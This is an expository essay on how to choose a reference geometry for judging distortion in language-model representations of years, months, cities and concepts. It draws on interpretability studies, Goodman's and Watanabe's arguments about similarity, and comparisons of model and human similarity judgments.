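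The results for time were also mixed. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a newspaper's world news for each day from May 2020 to October 2025. An axis built from early and late days ordered the days between them well but failed for days outside that interval. They attribute this to the axis following the changing topics of the news rather than time itself. Regularities in text can produce map-like arrangements by themselves. An axis like this recovers the order of events within a period but doesn't measure the time between them.

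### A model of Manhattan's streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, a small world they could describe completely, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

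All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted direction was a legal turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations in 91 to 99 percent of cases. For pairs of points that were not in its training data, the first model produced the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the board, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that are 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because a column is only forbidden once it is full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills on only one of them.

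They therefore tested longer continuations. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal for both. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every direction in it a probability above 1 percent. It passes the compression test if it accepts the same continuations after both routes. In the distinction test, the two taxis are in different situations, and the model should accept the continuations that are legal for one taxi but not for the other.

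| Training routes | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model of the streets would score 1 on both tests. Even the best of the three models treated two routes to the same situation differently about half the time.

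Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They kept all intersections in their true positions and added a false street only when the real ones couldn't account for a direction. The map still contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. Occasional errors don't explain this, because inserting random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

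The flaws affected how well the models handled detours. In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues randomly forced detours by choosing the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With no detours, the model trained on varying traffic completed 96 percent of its routes legally. This fell to 64 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being a detour, and to 4 percent when the chance was 10 percent. The random-walk model, which was trained on far more of the city's possible routes, did much better.

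The reference distance between two routes to the same situation is zero, so if a model places them apart, their stretch has no finite value. Vafa and colleagues tested predictions rather than distances between activations, so their scores are not distortion factors. Their results do show that a probe can find the right intersection almost every time in a model that doesn't consistently treat it as one place. The streets made a clear standard here because the training sequences contained only trips through them, whereas ordinary text about cities contains much more.

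### Which distance between two cities?

Lisbon is about 500 km from Madrid and 7,900 km from São Paulo, but it shares a language with São Paulo. We could combine distance and language into one measure by adding a fixed number of kilometres whenever two cities' languages differ. Madrid would then be closer to Lisbon if that number were below about 7,400, and São Paulo would be closer if it were above. Geography and linguistics don't determine what the number should be.

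Travel time is another possible reference. It isn't always a distance in the strict sense, because one-way streets can make the trip from A to B longer than the trip back, and no arrangement of points can reproduce that difference. Even distance in kilometres can be measured either along the Earth's surface or in a straight line through it, a choice that also came up with the circle of months.

Cities also differ in income, and language models' judgments of their residents can reflect this. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested six decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of labels instead of writing text. They had the models rate the residents of 2,000 places on intelligence, morality, work ethic, likability and attractiveness. Every model gave lower ratings on all five traits to residents of places with worse social and economic conditions,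 using infant mortality as a proxy for those conditions. They didn't examine the models' internal distances. But if a model did place poor cities close together, its arrangement could be accurate about income, distorted as a map and harmful as a basis for judging people.

### Goodman's case against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from the early 1970s (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" because a statement like "these two things are similar" has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect.

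One of Goodman's examples is the luggage at an airport. A bystander may sort the suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their owners and destinations. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. In another example, Goodman is thirsty and has three glasses, which contain water, hydrochloric acid and water with red food colouring. The first two look most alike because both liquids are clear, but for someone who wants a drink, the first and third are most alike because both are water.

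Even a simple, measurable quality can be put in more than one legitimate order. Goodman's example is musical pitch. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but there are good reasons to treat the two Cs as closer.

He compares similarity with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until we say what the train is moving relative to. "These two are similar" is also incomplete, but he thinks completing it makes the word "similar" unnecessary. If we add "in being red", we have only said that both are red.

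Researchers can still measure distortion if Goodman is right, as long as they specify the respect in which they compare the model with the world. A researcher who reports distortion relative to great-circle distance (the shortest route over the Earth's surface) has done this and doesn't need to mention similarity. Goodman's argument does rule out the unqualified claim that a model's representation of cities is distorted relative to the world. It also rules out averaging over respects to get a neutral overall distance, unless someone can justify the weights.

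### Watanabe's theorem

Counting all the possible properties that two things share does not avoid the choice of respects. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that any two different things share the same number of properties when all possible properties are counted. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

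Take two yes-or-no features of cities, being a national capital and lying on the coast. They produce four types:

- coastal capitals, such as Lisbon
- inland capitals, such as Madrid
- other coastal cities, such as Marseille
- other inland cities, such as Lyon

A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each type. What distinguishes one predicate from another is which types it is true of. There are two possibilities for each of the four types, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. Now count those that are true of both Lisbon and Madrid. These two must be included, while Marseille and Lyon can each be in or out, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. The same reasoning applies to any other pair. Lisbon and Lyon, which have neither of the original features in common, also share exactly four:

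| True of Lisbon and Madrid | True of Lisbon and Lyon |
|---|---|
| is a capital | is a coastal capital or an inland non-capital |
| is a capital or coastal | is a capital or inland |
| is a capital or inland | is coastal or not a capital |
| is a city | is a city |

With n types, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates. Goodman gets the same number of shared properties by counting the classes that two things both belong to.

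The theorem can also be put in terms of distance. Any two of the four types disagree on exactly 8 of the 16 predicates, so if distance is the number of disagreements, all four types are equally far apart. The imagined model with a separate direction for each country and no map has the same geometry. Against a reference that counts all properties equally, that model would be perfectly faithful and a correct map of the world would be distorted.

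Whether a property looks real or contrived depends on the vocabulary we start with. Most people will see "is a coastal capital or an inland non-capital" as a contrived combination because they start with "coastal" and "capital". Suppose we call such cities "matched" and start with "capital" and "matched" instead. Then "coastal" has to be defined as "a matched capital or an unmatched non-capital", and it looks contrived. Logic alone doesn't determine which vocabulary to start with, so anyone who wants a reference geometry from the world must argue that some properties matter more than others.

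### Can we single out the properties that matter?

Several philosophers have tried to supply such an argument. Their proposals do well for "Paris" but much less well for "justice".

W. V. O. Quine agreed in 1969 that counting shared properties is hopeless as long as any set of things defines a property. He started from natural kinds, such as chemical elements or animal species, which support successful predictions because what is true of one sample of copper, for example, tends to be true of the next. On his account, people are born with a rough sense of similarity shaped by natural selection, and science gradually replaces it with better standards. In chemistry, we can compare substances by the structure of their molecules. In geography, we can compare Paris with other cities by position, climate and elevation. But no science has found an underlying structure by which we could compare justice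 with mercy. We could fall back on people's sense of similarity, but then we would no longer be using the structure of the world as the standard.

David Lewis went further in 1983 by distinguishing a small number of natural properties, which make for real resemblance and which physics aims to discover, from the endless properties that correspond to arbitrary sets. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how easily they can be defined in terms of the natural ones. If he is right, only natural properties should count towards similarity, and Watanabe's theorem no longer applies. This would favour position in space as the reference for Paris, because position is as close to basic physics as any fact about a city. But position doesn't have to be the respect that matters, since a model that helps people find work abroad may do better to group cities by language, even though speaking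 Portuguese is a much less natural property. Nobody has a short definition of justice in physical terms, and a very long one would give us no usable distance between justice and fairness.

In Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, proposed in 2000, we compare things within particular spaces, such as a space of colours, a line of time or a scale of weight. Two things are similar if they lie close together in such a space. An ordinary property corresponds to a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The context determines which spaces are in use and how much each dimension counts. Every comparison therefore has an exact definition, which answers the charge that similarity is too vague for science. Goodman's central point still applies, because the context has to supply the respects in which things are compared and their weights.

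Some dimensions for Paris are easy to name, such as latitude, longitude and population. For justice, we could propose equality, desert and impartiality, but theories of justice disagree about how much each of these counts. An egalitarian would place a just society closer to an equal one than a libertarian would, and a reference geometry for justice would have to take a side in that dispute. Gärdenfors's spaces are also meant to describe how people think, so even a successful one would describe the world only indirectly, through human concepts.

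The distortion factor needs distances whose ratios mean something, so the existence of moral facts independent of anyone's opinion wouldn't be enough to provide a reference. If such facts exist, it might be a fact that a certain law is unjust, but we couldn't infer from this how far justice is from mercy, or whether that distance is twice the distance from justice to fairness.

### Where the standard is well defined

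The world can serve as the standard for a concept under three conditions. The items must stand for things that exist or happen. We must be able to name a quantity by which those things differ and measure it without asking people how similar the items seem. It must also make sense to say that one distance is twice another. If the things have only an order, as military ranks do, we can check whether the model preserves that order but can't calculate a distortion factor.

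| Items | One measurable distance | A rival |
|---|---|---|
| Years | time elapsed | none as obvious |
| Months | days apart on the calendar | difference in length of day |
| Cities | kilometres over the Earth's surface | travel time |
| Animal species | time since their last common ancestor | difference in body weight |
| Justice, mercy, equality | none | none |

Years come closest to having a single real-world standard, which is elapsed time. GPT-2 small spaces years logarithmically, so its representation of them is distorted by that standard, whatever explains the spacing. Months have at least two standards, position in the calendar and day length. March and September are half a year apart, the maximum distance in a yearly cycle, but their days are about equally long. A model that put them close together would distort their calendar positions but might represent day length quite accurately.

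Where the conditions hold, a distortion factor of 3 relative to great-circle distance means that a kilometre between one pair of cities corresponds to three times as much distance in the model's representation as a kilometre between another pair. The factor doesn't show why. The model may not have learned the geography, or it may have learned it but arrange the cities mainly by language.

To separate these cases, a researcher can isolate the part of the activations that varies with location, as Modell's method does, and measure distances there. Because the known coordinates help select that part, the researcher should compare distances using cities left out of the selection. If the distances match the map, the model represents the geography accurately, and the distortion in the full space comes from everything else it represents about cities.

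## Is a representation distorted if it mirrors its training data?

The statistics of a model's training text are another candidate for the reference geometry. A language model learns about years and cities from text, not from measurements of time or distance, and text has its own regularities. Writers mention January together with February more often than with July, and Wikipedia has far more articles about the two world wars than about the years between them. A representation that departs from the map or the calendar may still accurately reflect these statistics.

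### From word counts to vectors

The simplest such statistic is how often two words occur near each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is, so researchers compare them with chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that comparison:

PMI = log r, where r = P(i, j) ÷ (P(i) × P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) × P(j) is what this share would be if words came in random order. If two months occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is about 3.0. Words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of 0, and words that avoid each other have a negative one. (PMI also plays a part in the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.)

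Word2vec, a program from 2013, gives each word a single vector, the same in every sentence. It adjusts the vectors until words that occur near each other have a high dot product and random pairs have a low one. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that with enough dimensions, the best possible dot products are essentially the PMI values. In practice, a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and a vector usually has a few hundred dimensions, so the vectors can only approximate the table of PMI values. For a long time, nobody knew which approximation word2vec finds.

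Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. Its target is a table with the entries

M = 2(r − 1) ÷ (r + 1)

For r = 2, M is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. The two differ more at extreme values of r, because M stays between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity. The paper proves that vectors with d numbers learn the d leading components of this table. Each component has a weight and gives every word a score. Its contribution to the entry for two words is the product of their scores and its weight, and the leading components have the largest weights. The proof requires a particular weighting of the word pairs, but vectors trained with it on two billion words of Wikipedia closely resembled those of word2vec.

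### Why the months form a ring

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used this result in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* to explain the rings and curves that researchers keep finding. They assumed that how far two months' co-occurrence in text exceeds chance depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then exceed chance by as much as June and July do. This is approximately true in Wikipedia, where the excess falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

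If the assumption holds, moving every month forward by one place leaves the table unchanged. The components must fit this symmetry, and the patterns that do so on a cycle are waves. A cosine wave that is one month late is a mixture of the cosine and sine waves of the same frequency, so the components come in pairs, with one, two or more full cycles per year. For month number m, the coordinates on the first pair are

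a₁ cos(2πm/12) and a₁ sin(2πm/12)

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius a₁. Because of the exponential fall-off, slow waves have larger amplitudes than fast ones, and a plot of the two leading components therefore shows a circle. The next waves go up and down twice a year, which bends the ring into the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp. This accounts for the third dimension that Modell and colleagues noticed in the months of Mistral 7B. Faster waves add finer ripples.

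Years don't wrap around, so the symmetry breaks at both ends of the period. The components are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the leading two trace an open loop.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and with activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a ring and the years formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous American states, they built a table in which the similarity between two states depended only on their distance on the map. The table's leading components varied slowly across the country, and so did those of the word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma.

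Much of this agreement is visual. The map model's two parameters were set by eye, and the theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but not their absolute sizes. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so for a transformer like Gemma the theory is an analogy that fits well. Word embeddings with separate vectors for a word and its context also don't determine the distances, and the same is true of queries and keys in attention. The theory determines these distances by assuming a particular starting point for training.

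The theory also changes how we should interpret the maps and timelines that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered from Llama 2. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any coordinate, including a date. Karkada and colleagues fitted linear probes to the word vectors for 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020, then tested them on the other years. With suitable regularisation, the probes recovered the dates, and adding components made the estimates more precise. A program that only counts neighbouring words can therefore pass a test that seems to require knowledge of history.

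### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a ring just because the model copies how often each pair of months occurs together. In the table of co-occurrence statistics for their 25,000 words, they replaced the entry for every pair of months with the value for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. They left the other entries unchanged and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the table. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the original entries for those pairs.

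Other words still carried information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach" and "hurricane". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The weight of a seasonal component grows with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, so overwriting the 144 entries for the months hardly affects it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada, 2025) explains a similar effect for analogies. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is still near "queen" even after researchers remove the word pairs of that analogy from the corpus.

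The experiment is good evidence that the ring comes from text statistics, but it also makes "the statistics of the training data" ambiguous as a standard. The overwritten entries make all months equally unrelated, so a reference built only from them would put every pair at the same distance, and the ring would count as distorted. The ring would count as faithful if the reference also included how the months relate to the rest of the vocabulary. The second reference is more reasonable for a model that learned from the whole vocabulary, but the choice has to be stated.

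The word "may" raises a different problem because it is both a month and a verb. Its vector in a word embedding mixes the two senses and lies off the ring, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main directions. Gemma also placed "May" off the ring in every layer when the prompt was only the name of the month. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the deviation faded over successive layers. Arguably, the embedding accurately reflects how people use the string "may" but misrepresents the fifth month. Because text statistics describe strings rather than months, anyone who judges them against a calendar first has to decide which sense of the word counts.

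### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory beyond intervals on a line, a cycle or a map. They define a symmetry as any reversible change that maps a set of words onto itself without affecting the words' co-occurrence, such as replacing each month with the next. They proved that the full group of these symmetries determines which wave-like functions can make up the vectors. The text determines only how much each function contributes.

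One test of the theory used the 24 major and minor triads in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones. A table that gives the same value to chord pairs that these changes turn into each other captured 82 percent of the variation in how often the chords occur near each other. The learned vectors showed the circle of fifths, as the theory predicts, with C major next to G major rather than C sharp major. The average cosine between the predicted and learned positions was 0.98. It was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, but that test was weaker because the predictions used the model's own similarities instead of corpus counts.

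Goodman used musical pitch as an example of a quality with more than one legitimate order. Bach's chorales favour one of these, the circle of fifths, because he often moved between chords a fifth apart. Text is attractive as a standard mainly because the way people use words similarly determines how much each respect of comparison matters, so a researcher doesn't have to choose the weights. But the result depends on the corpus, and a book of chromatic exercises would presumably produce a different circle.

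The third test concerned stars and other celestial objects, which earlier researchers had found arranged on a sphere in large language models. Storan and colleagues showed that in five of seven models the arrangement follows spherical harmonics, the spherical counterpart of waves. They also placed the objects roughly where they are in the sky using only co-occurrences in four old astronomy books, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the recovered and true directions. Even a sample of 131,000 tokens preserved a good deal of the world's geometry in this case.

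### An exact copy that distorts the calendar

Co-occurrence can have the same symmetry as the calendar without the same distances. Suppose the similarity of two months in the text is exp(−interval ÷ 3 months), and a model reproduces these similarities exactly as dot products of unit vectors. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their similarity.

| Interval in months | Similarity | Distance in the model | Stretch against the calendar |
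|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.22 |

On the calendar, opposite months are six times as far apart as neighbouring ones. In the model the ratio is about 1.75, so the distortion factor is 6 ÷ 1.75, or about 3.4. The distances are still in the same order, so a rank-based RSA against the calendar would give a perfect score. If distance is measured along the ring instead, the factor is 1, as it was for the perfect circle of months.

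Against the text, the straight-line factor is also 1, since the model copies the similarities exactly. But this depends on how we convert similarities into distances. The formula −3 × log(similarity) recovers the intervals in months from the same similarities. If we used those intervals as the text's distances, they would match the calendar exactly, and the model would have a factor of 3.4 against both the text and the calendar. For word embeddings, the straight-line conversion is better justified, because training fits the dot products, which determine the straight-line distances.

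The distances also depend on each vector's dot product with itself, which the exponential curve fits badly for Wikipedia. Adding the same amount to every month's similarity with itself doesn't alter the waves, so Karkada and colleagues can ignore the misfit for their purposes, but it does alter the distances. If that similarity were 2 instead of 1 in the example, opposite months would be only 1.2 times as far apart as neighbours, and the distortion factor relative to the calendar would rise to about 5. A theory can therefore predict the shape of a representation correctly without determining its distortion factor.

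### Inherited and added distortion

For any pair of items, let w, t and m be their distances in the world, in the text and in the model. The distortion factors of the three comparisons, which we can write as D, are related by a simple bound:

1. Since m/w = (t/w) × (m/t), the largest m/w is at most the largest t/w times the largest m/t, and the smallest m/w is at least the smallest t/w times the smallest m/t.
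2. Dividing the largest by the smallest gives D(world, model) ≤ D(world, text) × D(text, model).

D(world, text) measures the distortion that a perfect copy of the text would have, and D(text, model) measures what learning adds. In the months example they are 3.4 and 1. Because the distortion factor is the same in both directions, the bound also implies that D(world, model) is at least D(world, text) ÷ D(text, model). If the text distorts the calendar by 3.4 and the model distorts the text by 1.2, the model distorts the calendar by between about 2.8 and 4.1.

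The minimum matters because learning can undo some of the text's distortion. Suppose the model in the months example has too few dimensions and keeps only the slowest pair of waves. The months then lie on a perfect circle, where opposite months are 3.9 times as far apart as neighbours. The model now distorts the text by a factor of 2.2, but its distortion of the calendar has fallen from 3.4 to 1.55. The smaller model is therefore worse when judged by the text but better when judged by the calendar. Karkada and colleagues observed something similar with American states, whose geography was clearer in word embeddings with few dimensions, which they attribute to such embeddings being less sensitive to noise.

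Separating the two kinds of distortion matters most when text gives a lopsided picture of the world. People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, which is called reporting bias. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. The curve of years from Wikipedia has kinks at the First and Second World Wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about those years. Years are equally long, so the kinks are a distortion relative to elapsed time. But the vectors come directly from the table of co-occurrences, so the kinks reflect the text. A better fit to the same text would not remove them, though a different selection of articles might.

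Karkada and colleagues trace a flaw in Gemma's representation of years to the way the model splits its input into tokens. It splits numbers into single digits, and years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, end up with similar vectors. For the same reason, one strong component of its representation of American states separates two-token names, like West Virginia, from shorter ones. The researchers left that component out of their comparison. A different tokeniser could help here even if the training text stayed the same.

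The logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2 small may or may not mirror its training text. That text may have dealt more with recent decades, but we can't tell from the shape of the curve alone. Someone would also have to measure the distances between years in the text.

### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

Pairwise counts ignore word order and most of the context, both of which a language model uses to predict the next token. The reference could instead be the geometry of the information an ideal predictor of the training data would need to track.

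This is easiest to define for data from a hidden Markov model, a machine with a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token. The list of probabilities is called a belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the machine is in one particular state.

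Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. The observer doesn't know at which point of the cycle the sequence starts:

| Digits seen so far | Belief that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
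|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit, but an ideal predictor has to distinguish between them because they give different predictions for the digit after that.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from two other machines. For the first, which has three states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They recorded the transformer's 64-dimensional activations and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared in that plane. It emerged gradually during training and was still visible when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

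An observer of the second machine can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs agreed closely with distances between the ideal beliefs (R² of 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the activations of all the layers were joined into one vector.

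The regression in these experiments chose both the directions and their scale. As with the probes for places and dates, the good fit shows that a linear formula can recover the beliefs, but not that distances in the full space are right. Good prediction doesn't even require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without one.

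Later work relied less on a fitted map and found a distortion caused by the architecture. Simplex, the research organisation behind these experiments, points out that Bayesian updating goes step by step, whereas an attention layer adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The group calculated the shapes that beliefs would form under this restriction, and these often differ considerably from the ideal ones. Principal component analysis, which uses no information about beliefs, showed roughly these restricted shapes after the first attention layer. The activations there are distorted relative to an ideal predictor, but close to the best that this kind of layer can compute.

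### Hidden states in natural language

For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs. The machines that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A comparable machine for English would have more states than a model has dimensions, so a model could represent the beliefs only in compressed form. Infinitely many machines can also generate the same sequences, and the researchers choose the smallest. That convention is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on another choice.

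In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes without knowing the hidden states. He found 13 groups of components whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. In five of them, position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single component did, on at least one of two test sets. None of the three randomly assembled groups in his table passed this test, though the caption mentions one that did. Steering the model towards particular corners gave less clear results, since the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

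Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to realistic text. A Gemma model wrote 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because he controlled the process, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the variable. A small transformer trained on the documents tracked these beliefs moderately well (R² of 0.49). He could identify the current direction from its activations 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit didn't depend on learning the ring structure.

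Jerpelea also asked how the eight values are arranged, which is what matters for a concept such as the months. He averaged the activations for each value and found a ring in the right order. He recognised that this could be an artefact, because activations just after a change may still carry traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour. When he used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two leading components. A weaker ring remained, accounting for 38 percent of the variation between the averages in one layer. The true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible ring orders, but it did not for the transformers trained on other text.

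Whether that ring is faithful depends on which beliefs serve as the reference. If the reference is certain beliefs, the eight points should all be the same distance apart, because certainty about one value is equally far from certainty about every other. Being sure that it is March, for example, would be as far from being sure that it is April as from being sure that it is September. But an ideal observer is seldom certain. If the variable was probably at the third value a moment ago, the second and fourth are the most likely alternatives, and averages of such beliefs would also form a ring. The ring in the transformer may therefore represent an arrangement of the values or the model's uncertainty about which value is active.

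## Can human similarity judgments be the standard?

People wrote the text that language models learn from, and we can ask them which concepts are alike. Psychologists have been turning such judgments into distances for decades. The method works even for concepts like justice and mercy, which no instrument can compare. If these distances serve as the reference geometry, a representation is distorted when it departs from the way people organise a domain. It could still be accurate about the world, because people's judgments can be wrong.

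### How judgments become distances

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three common methods on the same 30 words, half for reptiles and amphibians and half for tools.

The most direct method is pairwise rating. In one study, ten people rated all 435 pairs of words from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of words, and people may use the scale differently, with one giving a 5 where another would give a 3.

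Triplet tasks don't use a rating scale. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and removes the one that fits least. Given "body", "face" and "figure", someone might remove "figure". In the two-choice task, which Suresh and colleagues used, a person decides which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time in the odd-one-out task and half the time in the two-choice task, so a score of 52 percent is well above chance in the first but barely above it in the second.

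For feature norms, people list the properties of each thing, and raters then check which properties apply to which things. In the Belgian data that Suresh and colleagues reused, 1,003 people had listed features for 295 animals and artefacts. Two words are close if they share many features. Watanabe's theorem doesn't apply to this count because it includes only properties that people think of mentioning, so people in effect choose the respects in which things are compared.

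Triplet judgments must be converted into distances. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, divided all 9,880 triplets of 40 German nouns among 40 students. If a student removed "figure" from the triplet "body", "face" and "figure", the pair "body" and "face" got a 1, and the two pairs with "figure" got a 0. Each pair occurs in 38 triplets, and its similarity is the average of its 38 scores. If the students kept "body" and "face" together 30 times, their similarity would be 0.79. Every triplet produces one 1 and two 0s, so the average similarity over all pairs is always one third. Forty kinds of chair would therefore have the same average similarity as forty unrelated things, so the distances are meaningful only relative to the set of words.

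For larger sets, nobody can collect every triplet. THINGS, a widely used collection of 1,854 everyday objects, has more than a billion. Its creators collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people and fitted a space to them. Each object gets a vector, and s is the dot product of two vectors. The probability that people keep objects i and j together and remove k is

e^s(i,j) ÷ (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

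If s is 2 for one pair and 0 for the other two, people should keep that pair together 79 percent of the time. A program adjusts the vectors until these probabilities fit people's choices. Straight-line distances depend on each vector's product with itself, but no triplet compares an object with itself. The fitted distances therefore depend partly on the assumption that a limited number of dimensions is enough.

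### Do different methods give the same geometry?

If the three methods gave different distances, there would be no single human geometry. Suresh and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, computing how much of the variation in one method's distances the other accounts for. The share was 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings. The features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the other judgments came from American online workers about two decades later.

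This is good evidence that people share a rough arrangement of concrete objects. It is weaker evidence about finer distances, because more than half of the pairs consist of a reptile and a tool, so two methods could agree closely just by separating the two groups. The triplets and ratings also showed little structure within either group.

Suresh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The table shows how much of the variation in human distances each version of GPT-3's distances accounted for:

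| GPT-3's distances from | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The methods also agreed less with each other for the model than for people. The model's features and triplets shared 72 percent of their variation, and its ratings shared less than half with either. Suresh and colleagues suggested that people draw on a stable conceptual core in every task, and that a language model may lack one.

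GPT-3's ratings account for most of the discrepancy, so it may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Later work makes this more plausible but doesn't settle it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that the geometry of object concepts in Meta's Llama 3 70B hardly depended on which examples were in the prompt. With 24 or more examples, its correlation with the geometry from 120 examples was 0.97. But those prompts all posed the same task, so someone would have to repeat all three of Suresh's tasks with a current model to find out whether its answers now agree across tasks as well as people's do.

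### Answers and activations

The geometry inferred from a model's answers to similarity questions can differ from the geometry of its activations. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 small and mid-sized models with people on 2,539 two-choice triplets. Most people judged "cat" to be closer in meaning to "meow" than to "rat". In every model without instruction tuning (later training to follow instructions), the vector for "cat" was closer to the vector for "rat".

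The cosines in the best models agreed with the majority of people on 82 percent of the triplets, as did the average person. This comparison favours the models because Linhardt and colleagues used the same triplets to choose each model's best layer. It also favours people because each person's vote counts towards the majority. If seventeen people all guessed at random, each would agree with the majority about 60 percent of the time, while a model that guessed would agree with it 50 percent of the time.

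Linhardt and colleagues also put the questions to the instruction-tuned models in words. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5:

| Model size (parameters) | Agreement from vectors | Agreement from answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.70 |
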